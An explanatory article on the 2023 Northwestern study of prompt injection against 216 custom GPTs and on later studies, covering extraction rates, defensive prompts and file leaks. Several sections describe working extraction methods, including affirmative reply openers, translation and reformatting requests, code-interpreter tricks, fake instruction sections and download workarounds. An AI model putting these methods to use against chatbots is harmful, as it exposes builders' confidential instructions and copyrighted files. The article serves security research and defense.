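# The Northwestern study of prompt injection in 200+ custom GPTs

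## Custom GPTs and prompt injection in November 2023

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for other people with written instructions and, optionally, files and tools. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs on November 6, 2023, and within about two weeks researchers at Northwestern University had tested whether a stranger could extract the material inside them. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) report in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* that they sent simple requests in plain English to 216 custom GPTs. They obtained the instructions of 210, and uploaded files from all 24 whose files they tried to get.

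### The parts of a custom GPT

The builder of a custom GPT is the person or organization that sets it up, which takes no programming. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPTs* (2023), gave the examples of a helper for board game rules, a math tutor for children and a sticker designer. The central part of a custom GPT is the system prompt, the builder's written instructions that the model processes before the user's message.

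In the first week, the software developer Simon Willison described the rest of the setup screen in *Exploring GPTs* (2023). Builders could add a name, a logo, a short description and up to four sample questions. They could also upload knowledge files, which are documents the custom GPT can use when answering. Switches turned on web browsing, image generation and the code interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run code in an isolated workspace. Builders could also add "actions", which connect the custom GPT to outside services.

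OpenAI published almost nothing about how the knowledge files worked. Willison concluded that they used a standard retrieval scheme. The system cuts each document into short passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. The model then receives those passages along with the question. If the builder has switched on the code interpreter, the same files are also in its workspace, where code can open them.

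For an action, the builder describes the outside service in a fixed format. According to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025), the model uses this description to decide whether the service would help with a user's request and, if so, rewrites the request as structured data. The service replies, and OpenAI's system includes the reply in the answer. A travel assistant could look up hotel listings this way.

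The user sees much less than this. A custom GPT opens as an ordinary chat window with a name, a logo and some sample questions. The instructions do not appear, and in November 2023 there was no button to show them. Willison wanted one. He did not like using a chatbot that a stranger had instructed out of his sight, and he asked OpenAI for a "view source" option. (The builder's view had limits too: OpenAI did not share users' chats with builders.)

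At first only paying customers could use custom GPTs, and they found them through shared links, a "discover" page or independent directories. OpenAI had promised to open a GPT Store later that November but did not open it until January 2024. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches GPT Store to let users share custom chatbots* (2024) reported OpenAI's count of more than 3 million custom GPTs by then. The Northwestern tests therefore took place while builders were still preparing for the store's opening. OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs, and its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* sets December 11, 2026 as the standard date for Enterprise customers.

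### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it: the model computes the probability P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) of each candidate, and the system picks from among the likely ones. In a custom GPT, the run of tokens starts with the builder's text and continues with the user's. Write p for the system prompt, q for the user's query and f for the model. The reply r, in the notation of Wei and Xue, is then

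r = f(p ⊕ q)

where ⊕ means that the second text follows directly on the first.

Suppose a recipe assistant has a four-sentence system prompt telling it to suggest dinners that take under thirty minutes, assume the cook owns one pan, leave out peanuts, and keep these instructions confidential. A user asks what to make with eggs and spinach. The model receives the prompt and the question as five sentences in a row, and the most likely continuation is a recipe, probably for a frittata.

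A second user asks for the exact wording of whatever came before the question. The model again receives five sentences in a row. It could plausibly refuse, which fits the fourth sentence, or copy the builder's four sentences, which fits the fifth. Copying text from the input is among the easiest things a language model does. The result depends on the model's training, on the phrasing of the fourth and fifth sentences, and partly on luck, because ChatGPT chooses its tokens with some randomness. A user who gets a refusal can therefore ask again and may get a different answer.

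Nothing in the formula enforces confidentiality. A normal web application can keep a password in a database and check permissions before showing any of it to a visitor. The builder of the recipe assistant can't do the equivalent, because the model has to read p to follow it. The request for confidentiality is part of the text of p, so it makes a refusal more likely but can't guarantee one.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 receive the system prompt as a separate "system message", and OpenAI trained both models to follow such messages. The separation only marks which text is the system prompt and which came from the user, and the model still processes both.

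Users can extract knowledge files for the same reason. Once the retrieval scheme has given the model a passage, the model can repeat it as easily as it can repeat p, and Willison expected that a patient user could piece together a whole document from such fragments. The code interpreter is faster, because the model can write code that copies the complete file and offers the user a download link, without reciting any of it. File leakage, the disclosure of a knowledge file to a user, can therefore happen through text in the chat or through a download.

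### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is input text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. In November 2022, a year before custom GPTs existed, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* divided it into two types by the attacker's goal. The types are goal hijacking, which makes the model print text the attacker chose instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking, which makes the model print its own instructions.

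Perez and Ribeiro tested goal hijacking and prompt leaking on GPT-3, using 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Goal hijacking worked in up to 58.6% of cases with a hostile target sentence, and in 70% with a harmless one. Prompt leaking was harder, with a direct demand to print the instructions succeeding 2.9% of the time and a demand disguised as a spelling check succeeding 23.6% of the time. The most capable model they tested was the easiest to hijack, at 58.6%, compared with 13.8% for the smallest version of GPT-3. This suggests that better models may not fix the problem by themselves, since a model that follows instructions better will also follow an attacker's instructions better, unless it is trained to recognize whose instructions count.

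Both of these attacks are direct injection, because the attacker enters the prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's chatbot retrieves. Applications had begun to feed models web pages, emails and documents, and models cannot reliably distinguish content to read from instructions to follow. Greshake and colleagues showed that text hidden from the reader of a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had it open beside that page. They listed theft of personal data, fraud and the spread of malicious links among the possible results, and warned of emails that would make an assistant send the same instructions to its owner's contacts.

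The recipe assistant could suffer either kind of injection. If it can browse the web, hidden text on a food blog might make it recommend a particular shop, and the user is then the victim. The Northwestern study covers only direct injection, in which the user is the attacker and the builder is the victim. Yu and colleagues study "system prompt extraction", which Perez and Ribeiro call prompt leaking. They add the theft of files, which matters more for custom GPTs because their builders upload documents.

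### What builders could have known

Four months before the launch, *Prompts Should not be Seen as Secrets* (Zhang and Ippolito, July 2023) had measured how often prompt extraction works. Earlier reports of leaked prompts were mostly anecdotes. Somebody would post what looked like Bing Chat's hidden instructions, and outsiders could not check whether the text was real or the model had made it up. Zhang and Ippolito got around this by building the services themselves, so they could compare each extracted text with the real prompt. They took 200 opening messages from a site where people share ChatGPT conversations and 153 prompts from a public collection of role descriptions, and installed each one as the hidden prompt of a small test service.

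Zhang and Ippolito then sent every service five fixed requests. They counted a prompt as extracted if at least one reply matched it closely, scoring 0.6 or more on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. On average across the two collections, they extracted 81.9% of the prompts from GPT-4 and 89.0% from GPT-3.5, even though both models received the prompt as a separate system message. These rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 23.6% for GPT-3, because Zhang and Ippolito tried five different requests per prompt and needed only one to work.

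They also tried a defense outside the model, a filter that compared each reply with the hidden prompt and blanked the reply if the two shared any sequence of five words. The filter blocked all extraction by the original requests. Then they asked the models to disguise the output, for instance by putting a symbol between words or shifting every letter along the alphabet.

| Model | Prompts extracted, no filter | Prompts extracted, filter on, output disguised |
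|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.0% | 67.2% |
| Vicuna-13B (a smaller open model) | 73.1% | 29.7% |

The filter protected the weakest model fairly well, apparently because that model was bad at disguising text. It did not help with GPT-4, which could disguise text well.

A real attacker has no copy of the true prompt to compare against, and so can't be sure that an extracted text is genuine. Zhang and Ippolito addressed this by sending several different requests and checking whether the replies agreed, since invented text should vary from one reply to the next while a real prompt stays the same. They trained a classifier to judge the agreement, and when it labeled a text as genuine, it was right more than 75% of the time.

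Zhang and Ippolito had installed the prompts as they found them, without adding any order to keep them secret, so their evidence did not rule out that a firm order would have helped. A passage that tells the model not to reveal its instructions or files is called a defensive prompt, and in November 2023 builders were eagerly sharing them. When the Northwestern group wrote up its results, one Twitter thread recommending such a prompt had over 588,000 views and around 3,000 bookmarks. The number of people who took the advice was probably closer to the bookmark count, but even that is a guess. Willison described Twitter as full of such prompts and thought that all of them would fail.

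A builder who added a passage telling a custom GPT not to reveal its prompt, asked for the prompt once and was refused would understandably trust the passage. OpenAI kept the instructions out of the user's view and had announced that builders would earn money according to how many people used their custom GPTs. Willison noted that this plan implies there is something in custom GPTs worth protecting.

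Public warnings that users could download a custom GPT's files appeared in the first week. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported that Levels.fyi, a salary analysis company, had uploaded a spreadsheet so that its custom GPT could draw charts. Users found that they could download the spreadsheet by asking the chatbot which files it had and then asking for the file. By November 14, OpenAI was showing builders a notice at upload that conversations might include file contents and that users could download files if the code interpreter was on. The risk was therefore publicly known when the Northwestern group published, but nobody had yet counted how many custom GPTs were vulnerable.

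The harm from a leak depended on what the builder had put into the GPT. Some custom GPTs consist only of instructions. The one Willison called his most useful, which explains the jargon in any text a user pastes into it, is three short paragraphs long, and anyone who obtains them can reproduce it. Yu and colleagues stressed the creative work that goes into such prompts and the risk that someone would copy one and publish it under another name. A copy could also take a share of the builder's income once usage-based payments began, though in November 2023 these had only been promised. A custom GPT that depends on an outside service is harder to clone, because its instructions don't include the service.

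A leaked file is harder to remedy than a leaked prompt. A builder can rewrite a copied prompt but cannot recall a customer list, and may have no right to share a document licensed from someone else. Willison advised builders to publish their prompts instead of guarding them, as he did with his own, which suits a hobbyist with a few paragraphs of instructions. For files, The Decoder advised against uploading anything that other people must not download.

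## The November 2023 tests of 216 custom GPTs and a defensive prompt

Yu and colleagues posted their paper to the preprint server arXiv on November 20, 2023. A May 2024 revision added a sixth author, Sabrina Yang. The group also presented the work as a poster at a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models at the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The first of the paper's two experiments tested 216 custom GPTs, 16 from OpenAI and 200 from third parties. In the second, the researchers tried to get past a defensive prompt in four custom GPTs of their own.

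### How the first test worked

The researchers started with each custom GPT's metadata, which OpenAI's interface exposed to anyone who knew where to look. It included the names and sizes of the knowledge files and the schemas of any actions, which are fixed-format descriptions of the outside services. Reading the metadata required no prompt injection, but it was useful preparation because an attacker who knows a file's name can ask for that file directly.

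Other people found the same information by another route. In the OpenAI forum thread *😱 Concerns About File Information Extraction from GPTs Uploads*, a builder posting as alex-feel reported that an independent directory of custom GPTs listed the names and sizes of the builder's own files. The data was in the source code of the page that visitors saw before logging in. One record, last updated on November 15, was for a chatbot that offered an entrepreneur's advice on startups. The record's instructions field was blank, but it listed three text files of tweets, podcasts and blog posts, with their exact sizes in bytes. The directory's owner replied in the thread that the names came straight from OpenAI's pages and that the site could not download the files.

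The Northwestern group had to ask the model for the contents. In *Custom GPT Security Analysis*, the online repository that accompanies the paper, Yu, Wu and colleagues list four requests, one for each combination of target (system prompt or file) and code interpreter setting (on or off). With the code interpreter off, they asked the model to write the text out in the chat, stopping after 50 lines if a file was long. With it on, they asked the model to convert the text to a simple format and offer it as a download.

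All four requests also told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase announcing that the text would follow. A model chooses each word based partly on what it has already written, so after a opening that agrees to hand over the instructions, it is much more likely to continue with them than to refuse.

In the last step, the authors checked whether the reply contained the target. If it did not, they tried again, making up to three attempts in total for each custom GPT. They had no originals to compare the replies with, a weakness that later studies addressed.

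### What the first test found

The authors obtained the system prompts of 210 of the 216 custom GPTs they tried, or 97.2%. The table separates the prompt and file results by tool. The intervals in the last column, calculated from the counts with the standard exact method for proportions, give the range of true rates that fit each result reasonably well.

| Target | Code interpreter | Form requested | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
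|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Off | Text in the chat | 90 of 96 | 93.8% | 87–98% |
| System prompt | On | Download | 120 of 120 | 100% | 97–100% |
| Knowledge file | Off | Text in the chat | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |
| Knowledge file | On | Download | 14 of 14 | 100% | 77–100% |

For system prompts as a whole, the interval runs from about 94% to 99%, so in mid-November 2023 a stranger who asked for a custom GPT's instructions would usually get text that looked like them.

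The 100% success rate for leaking files is imprecise because it rests on only 24 successes. If the true rate were 86%, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 2.7% of the time, just above the 2.5% cutoff for the usual 95% confidence interval. The data are therefore consistent with about one custom GPT in seven keeping its files. Different outcomes also counted as leaks. A download gave the attacker a converted copy of the file, while a leak in the chat could be only the first 50 lines of a long document. Still, the result agrees with what journalists were seeing. The Decoder tried the download on its own custom GPT that month and needed only one request.

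These intervals are valid only if the 216 GPTs resemble a random sample of all custom GPTs. The researchers kept the list of targets private, so nobody else can check how typical they were. The population was also changing quickly. Most of the 3 million custom GPTs that OpenAI counted in January 2024 probably didn't exist at the time of the tests.

The 97.2% success rate is per custom GPT, and a single request may have worked less often. If every custom GPT were equally easy to attack and each try independently succeeded 70% of the time, the probability of three failures in a row would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, close to the observed failure rate of 2.8%. Real custom GPTs surely differed from one another, so 70% is only an illustration. Even so, a single refusal was weak evidence that a custom GPT would protect its prompt.

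All six failures came from custom GPTs without the code interpreter. Is that a coincidence? If the six had fallen at random among the 216, the chance of all of them landing in the group of 96 would be

96/216 × 95/215 × 94/214 × 93/213 × 92/212 × 91/211 ≈ 0.007

This calculation, Fisher's exact test, makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the code interpreter was responsible. The researchers sent the two groups different requests, and asking for a converted file may work better than asking for a recitation, whatever tools are available. Builders who switched the tool on may also have written different kinds of prompts. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to send both groups the same request, or switch the tool on and off in the same custom GPT.

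### Four experts against a defensive prompt

Some builders were confident that they could protect their work. In the forum thread about file names, one participant reported putting a "HEAVY security prompt" into custom GPTs that held PDF and Excel data, and said that "so far not even I can break it". The second experiment tested whether such confidence was justified by having people who had not written the defense attack it.

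The researchers built four custom GPTs. Two held a secret in the system prompt and two held it in a knowledge file, and only one GPT in each pair had the code interpreter. The secret was a set of rules for generating images. The researchers placed a defensive prompt above it, of the type then circulating among builders. In the first pair, the prompt forbade the model to write out the exact instructions under any circumstances. In the second pair, it forbade the model to give or print the attached file. Both versions included a stock refusal that began "Sorry, bro! Not possible".

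Four of the authors, whom the paper calls experts, then attacked each custom GPT with up to ten queries they wrote themselves. They knew the file's name and whether the code interpreter was on, which an outsider could also have found out. An attack succeeded if any of the queries obtained the target information. The table gives the number of queries each expert needed.

| Target | Code interpreter | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Queries in total |
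|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Off | Failed | 9 | Failed | Failed | 39 |
| System prompt | On | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 23 |
| Knowledge file | Off | 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| Knowledge file | On | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 13 |

In the revised paper, the authors wrote that the experts bypassed the defense in all cases. This is true in the sense that at least one expert extracted the secret from each of the four custom GPTs, but only 13 of the 16 pairings of an expert with a custom GPT succeeded. A builder might reasonably care about both figures. One person who extracts a prompt can post it online for everyone, but a defense that stops three out of four attackers within ten queries still provides some protection.

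The second test compares the code interpreter's effect more fairly, because the two GPTs in each pair had the same text and the same defense. For system prompts the difference was large: one expert succeeded with the tool off, and all four succeeded with it on. But there were only eight pairings of an expert with a GPT, and if three failures were spread among them at random, all three would fall in the same condition about one time in seven. For files the difference was smaller, 13 queries against 19, and all four experts succeeded either way.

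The attackers' results also varied widely. The second expert needed 13 queries to get through all four custom GPTs and was the only one to defeat the hardest. The fourth used 30 queries and still failed on one. There were too few people to tell how much of this difference was due to skill, but four other experts could easily have produced different results.

### Why the defense failed

The defensive prompts forbade writing out the exact instructions, but most of the successful requests asked for something else that disclosed the same text. The experts asked the model to translate its instructions into another language and back, or to arrange them as a numbered list. A person told to keep a document secret would see that a translation gives it away, but the model did not always apply the ban to a translation request.

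The code interpreter gave the experts more tasks to choose from. Some asked the model to use a standard formula to measure how similar its instructions were to an unrelated sentence. The reply contained only a harmless score, but to calculate it the model had to put both texts into a program, which ChatGPT let users open and read. Experts also asked the model to encode the file in a different alphabet, or convert it to another format with explanatory comments. Zhang and Ippolito's output filter had failed for a similar reason, when GPT-4 disguised the text the filter was meant to catch.

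The files were also vulnerable because the defensive prompt covered requests for the attached file but left the system prompt unprotected. When an expert asked about the instructions, the model sometimes treated the file as part of them and disclosed it as well. The builder had thought of the two as separate, but the builder's text told the model to consult the file for its requirements, so it is understandable that the model did not separate them.

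One type of request worked against all four custom GPTs, with small changes in wording. It imitated the start of a new section of the instructions, asked the model to repeat what came earlier, and told it to begin its reply by announcing permission. The authors found this worrying because an attacker could use the request on any custom GPT without studying it first. Four custom GPTs with closely related defenses are weak evidence that the request would work on all of them, but it does exploit the way the model reads the builder's text and the user's text as one sequence, which lets a user write in the builder's style.

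### How much persistence adds

Yu and colleagues warned that ten queries was a modest allowance, and that real attackers could make many more. Their own data allow a rough estimate of what more queries would do. Against the custom GPT that held out best, the four experts sent 39 queries and succeeded once, a rate of about 2.6% per query. If every query were an independent try with that chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 queries would be

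1 − (1 − 1/39)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

An attacker could send 100 messages in a day or two, even under ChatGPT's usage limits, so on this estimate the best of the four defenses would not have lasted long.

The estimate is very rough, partly because it depends on a single success. One success in 39 tries is compatible with a true rate of about 0.06% to 13.5% per query. Over 100 queries, the chance of at least one success could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to nearly 100%.

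It is also doubtful that the queries are independent. An attacker has a limited stock of ideas, and if the model reliably refuses one, twenty variations on it are little more likely to succeed than a single attempt. This makes 93% too high. But attackers also learn from refusals and from each other. The experts' ninth query was presumably better than their first, and once one person finds a request that works, others can copy it. The authors published their successful requests in the repository. For someone who has read them, the number of queries hardly matters, and success depends on whether OpenAI has since trained the model to refuse those particular requests.

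So the warning is right that persistence matters, but the experiment cannot reliably measure how much. Later work tested defensive prompts on more custom GPTs and on newer models.

### Advice, disclosure and the first fixes

The authors recommended that builders turn off the code interpreter in any custom GPT that does not need it. They also strongly advised against putting any confidential information in system prompts or knowledge files, because a defensive prompt alone is not adequate protection.

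The second recommendation has much better support. It follows from the first test whatever the exact rates were, and it doesn't depend on which defense a builder chooses. The advice to turn off the code interpreter is sensible for a custom GPT that only answers questions, because the GPT loses almost nothing and can no longer produce a downloadable copy. But all four experts obtained the file's contents without the tool, so turning it off would not have made it safe to upload a customer list. A participant in the forum thread suggested treating knowledge files as public and keeping anything secret on an outside service that the custom GPT reaches through an action. The builder runs that service and can limit how much any user gets from it.

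The Northwestern group reported its findings to OpenAI, and the metadata route it had used was later closed, but the fix was narrow. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined metadata collected in July 2024 and could still read the number, types and ID codes of a custom GPT's files. OpenAI's server also still sent file names and sizes to the user's browser in a message at the start of each conversation.

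Yu and colleagues noted in the repository that by November 16 some of the experts' requests no longer worked even after five tries, and they suspected an update by OpenAI. Five failures are decent evidence of a change, because a request that had worked half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. The November 16 date also means that the experts' original successes with those requests came in the first ten days after the launch, when OpenAI had barely begun to respond to complaints about leaks.

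In January 2024, InfoQ's *Custom GPTs from OpenAI May Leak Sensitive Information* reported that the security company Adversa AI had also extracted prompts, the names of connected services and the contents of documents, and that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses Adversa AI had reported. By the time Shen and colleagues tested downloads, OpenAI had blocked the simplest method, which was to click a link to the original file. The link worked for the GPT's builder but gave ordinary users an error message. Shen and colleagues also found a way around this block.

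Nobody can now repeat the main experiment exactly, because the researchers deleted everything they had extracted, for ethical reasons, and declined to share the list of targets. They did put the four custom GPTs from the second experiment online so that others could attack them, but these will also become unavailable because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*.

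## Larger studies of custom GPTs, 2024 and 2025

After the GPT Store opened, several research groups ran similar tests on many more custom GPTs. Their success rates for extracting system prompts were close to the 97.2% that Yu and colleagues reported. Their rates for knowledge files ranged from zero to nearly 100%, mostly because the groups counted different things as a leak.

### System prompts

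In February 2024, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, found that 7,706 of the 10,000 custom GPTs with the most conversations were still available. A plain request for the instructions worked on 6,733 (87.4%). Repeating the request worked on 148 more, so some of the first refusals were due to chance. The group then asked the remaining GPTs, in three languages, how to build an identical GPT, which added only 39. That spring, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, got the instructions from 92% of 1,000 custom GPTs, though their sample favored GPTs with tools for code and files.

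Wei, Zhao, Xue and Fan ran the largest test, reported in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*. They drew 10,000 custom GPTs at random from three bands of popularity, ranging from obscure to famous. Simple requests worked on 9,515. Disguising the request as a different task, such as a translation or a spelling check, worked on 161 of the other 485, and refining the requests by hand worked on another 217. The total was 9,893, or 98.9% (the paper gives 98.8%). They allowed up to ten tries at each stage, while Yu and colleagues had stopped after three, so the higher success rate does not mean that custom GPTs had become easier to attack.

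*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 92% of 14,904 custom GPTs leaked their system prompts after a single simple request. However, the paper's counts by category add up to 4,318 leaks among roughly 4,650 GPTs, because the researchers used only 200 from each of two large groups, "Other" and uncategorized. The percentage hardly changes, and 4,650 is still a large sample.

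*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) reports the most recent test and the lowest success rate. One basic request worked on 80.2% of the store's top-ranked GPTs, which by then ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5, and the best alternative method worked on 84.2% of the rest.

| Study | Test period | Custom GPTs tested | What counted as success | Prompts obtained |
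|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 | 7,706 of the most used | Reply appeared to give the instructions | 87.4% at first, 89.8% in the end |
| Su and colleagues | Spring 2024 | 1,000, chosen partly for their tools | Reply appeared to give the instructions | 92.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | July to October 2024 | 10,000 at all levels of popularity | Reply contained OpenAI's standard opening line | 95.2% with simple requests, 98.9% in the end |
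| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Early 2025 | About 4,650 | Reply scored as leak or no leak | 92.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 96 top-ranked | Reply gave the prompt as requested | 80.2% with the basic request |

These results confirm the main finding of 2023 and suggest that the most popular custom GPTs were somewhat harder to attack, perhaps because their builders had more to protect. From March to August 2024, Zhang and colleagues repeated their extraction every week on the 500 most used GPTs, and the success rate was more than ten percentage points lower than in February. The extraction worked every time on 110 of the 196 GPTs that stayed on the list throughout. On another 36, it worked at first and later failed. The group attributes the later failures to builders improving their defenses. A change to OpenAI's model could also have caused some of them, but it would probably have affected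 more of the 110 as well.

### Which defensive prompts worked

Wei and colleagues used a language model to look for defensive prompts in the instructions they had extracted. They counted 2,157 custom GPTs with such prompts, about a fifth of the sample. Simple requests worked on 77.5% of these, disguised requests on another 7.5%, and hand-refined requests on another 10.1%. For 2.5%, the researchers could not get the instructions but imitated them by asking the GPT about its functions and writing instructions to match. They got nothing from the remaining 2.5%.

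The figure of 2,157 involves some guesswork. The percentages imply that it includes all 485 GPTs that resisted simple requests, but the researchers never saw the instructions of 107 of them. Those 107 probably had defensive prompts, since they refused. The count may also miss some defended GPTs, because some replies disclosed everything except the defensive passage.

The weakest defensive prompts only forbade disclosure. Better ones added examples of requests to refuse and a set reply to give. The strongest also described suspicious user behavior and told the model to give the set reply to anything outside the GPT's subject. Stronger defenses were longer and took up a larger share of the instructions.

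This is only a correlation, because Wei and colleagues sorted the GPTs by which attack had worked and then read their defenses. Builders who write long defenses may also do other things differently. Long defenses were still unreliable. Some GPTs disclosed their instructions in response to a request that the builder had listed as forbidden, possibly because the model chooses its words with some randomness. Others refused a direct request but disclosed their instructions if the attacker started with an unrelated calculation. About 95% of the defended GPTs revealed their instructions to a patient enough attacker, which fits the 2023 experiment in which at least one of four experts got past every defense.

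### Checking a prompt without the original

All these success rates have the same weakness as the 2023 test. The researchers had no access to the real system prompts of other people's custom GPTs. A model can invent instructions or skip a paragraph, and the reply will still look like a success. Wei and colleagues used a program to check each reply for the standard line that OpenAI puts at the start of every custom GPT's instructions. But that line is public, and some of their requests quoted the start of it, so a reply could pass the check without containing any of the builder's text.

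They therefore tested some of the extracted prompts in two other ways. First, they picked 500 GPTs that had revealed their prompts in response to simple requests and extracted each prompt three times, using a different request each time. For 80.5% of these GPTs, the texts were more than 90% similar on measures of shared words, word order and meaning. Most of the others differed for mundane reasons, such as replies that included OpenAI's own instructions for the built-in tools.

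As in Zhang and Ippolito's earlier check, agreement between tries is good evidence that the model did not make the text up. It does not prove that the text is the full prompt, because some errors repeat. If a model skips the defensive passage every time, three extractions will match but all be incomplete. A builder can also supply a stock answer. One week in March 2024, Zhang and colleagues found 17 popular GPTs that all gave the same two-sentence reply, in which the only information was the name "GPT". Three tries on any of those could have returned the same text without it being the prompt.

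As a second check, Wei and colleagues built a new GPT from each of 50 of the prompts they had obtained with hand-refined requests, then put the same questions to the copy and the original. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the copies' answers scored 0.814 against the originals'. Two rounds of answers from the same original scored 0.825 against each other, so the copies behaved almost exactly like the originals.

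This measure is not very sensitive. Imitations that the researchers made without obtaining the instructions scored 0.768, while the originals scored 0.808 when compared with themselves. A copy missing one paragraph could therefore easily pass. Zhang and colleagues made a more informative comparison, though with only three GPTs. On a measure of shared vocabulary, their copies scored 0.82 to 0.87 when asked about their functions, while unrelated GPTs with similar names and purposes scored 0.17 to 0.42.

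Most of the extracted prompts are therefore probably genuine, or nearly so. The share that was both complete and accurate must be somewhat lower than the published rates, both in 2023 and later, but nobody has measured how much lower.

### Knowledge files in the chat and as downloads

Shen and colleagues did find a ground truth for files in the messages that OpenAI's server sent to the user's browser, which included the real file names. They compared these with the names in the model's replies. With the code interpreter on, the replies were 84.2% accurate. With it off, accuracy fell to 65.4%, mainly because some replies left out files and others listed files that did not exist. The tool probably helps because the model can run code to list the files in its workspace instead of guessing.

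This casts some doubt on the 2023 result of 10 leaks out of 10 without the tool, because those leaks were unchecked text printed in the chat. Yu and colleagues did ask for files that existed, and the accuracy figures, which cover only names, can't be used to calculate a corrected rate for contents. Still, a few of the ten texts may well have been incomplete or partly invented.

Downloads are easier to verify, because the attacker gets a file. Shen and colleagues tried to download the original files of 450 randomly chosen GPTs. They succeeded with 284 of the 296 that had the code interpreter and with none of the 154 without it.

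| Study | Code interpreter | What counted as a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Off | Text in the chat | 10 of 10 |
| Yu and colleagues | On | Download of a converted copy | 14 of 14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | On or off | File contents, requested through links | 335 of 2,638 |
| Su and colleagues | On or off | Leak judged from the reply | 412 of 1,000 |
| Shen and colleagues | On | Download of an original file | 284 of 296 |
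| Shen and colleagues | Off | Download of an original file | 0 of 154 |

The 0 of 154 and 10 of 10 results are compatible because a custom GPT without the code interpreter has no workspace from which to offer a download, but the model can still recite what it retrieves. With the tool on, the newer test gives a much narrower estimate. The 14 successes in 2023 were consistent with any true success rate above about 77%, while 284 of 296 puts the rate between roughly 93% and 98%.

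The downloads worked because OpenAI's access controls blocked users from downloading the original file but not a copy, which the model could create in the workspace if a user asked. Su and colleagues had also noticed in 2024 that custom GPTs shared a workspace when the same user opened them around the same time, so an attacker could use one badly protected GPT to reach the files of the others.

Some files leaked without prompt injection. When a custom GPT searched its files, the server sent their text to the user's browser. The page did not display this text, but anyone who monitored the connection could read it. Shen and colleagues found that this exposed 55.3% of the files in the GPTs they examined, starting with the smallest files and stopping at about 100,000 tokens per GPT. This happened whether the user asked for the files or typed a single space. A defensive prompt could not have prevented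 it, because the server disclosed the text, not the model.

The access rules also help explain why Zhang and colleagues obtained file names from 88% of the GPTs that had files but contents from only 12.7%. They blamed unexplained problems on OpenAI's side, while Shen and colleagues concluded that the cause was OpenAI's block on downloading originals. The 12.7% therefore mostly reflects how well that block worked against a simple request for links, and is weak evidence of how many files an attacker could have obtained in other ways.

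The 41.2% rate from Su and colleagues is hard to interpret because they did not report how many of their 1,000 GPTs had files to leak. If only half did, the rate among those would be 82%. They also observed that the resistant GPTs had a code interpreter setting that stopped users from running code, which fits the later download results.

### A small test of defenses for files

Of the 12 GPTs that had the code interpreter but did not leak their files, a technical error prevented the leak in six, and the other six had defensive prompts. Shen and colleagues tested three of these defensive prompts in new GPTs, first combining each with three ordinary system prompts and then using it alone. Each new GPT held four test files. The table shows the share of these files that they could download.

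| Defensive prompt | With system prompt 1 | With system prompt 2 | With system prompt 3 | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long set of confidentiality rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Set refusal for questions about files or how the GPT works | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three short sentences, including a ban on copying and downloading files | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same defensive text could protect every file in one GPT and none in another, so a builder can't assume that a borrowed defense will work. The shortest defense did best, which seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding about length, but it was also the only one that mentioned copying, the method the attack used.

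It also told the model to answer only questions about Magento, a program for running online shops, so the model may have refused simply because the request was off topic. Most builders would not want that restriction. One of the test GPTs was supposed to imitate Socrates and would not be much use under it. The test was also very small, with one GPT per combination and only one kind of attack, and a determined attacker would have tried others.

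### Copyrighted files and identical prompts

Shen and colleagues examined 566 of the PDFs they had downloaded. Two of the researchers read each file and agreed on 94.7% before discussing the rest. They found explicit copyright notices forbidding reproduction in 163 files (28.8%). These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, internal forms from a listed company worth about $400 million, and training materials for certification exams that cost over $2,000.

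Valuable documents were exposed, but researchers downloaded these copies, and the finding does not show that anyone else did. For many of the books, the builder probably committed the first infringement by uploading them without permission. This is uncertain for any particular file, because a copyright notice does not show whether the builder owned the work or had a license.

The evidence that people copied prompts is thinner. Wei and colleagues found 12 pairs of custom GPTs from different builders with practically identical instructions. Ten pairs were no longer available, and the other two were writing aids. Zhang and colleagues found two GPTs with identical prompts, ranked third and eighth in the same store category. They also found that an average of 14 GPTs a week in the top 500 gave replies that closely matched another's, but in half of these cases the extraction had failed and the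 matching text was only a refusal.

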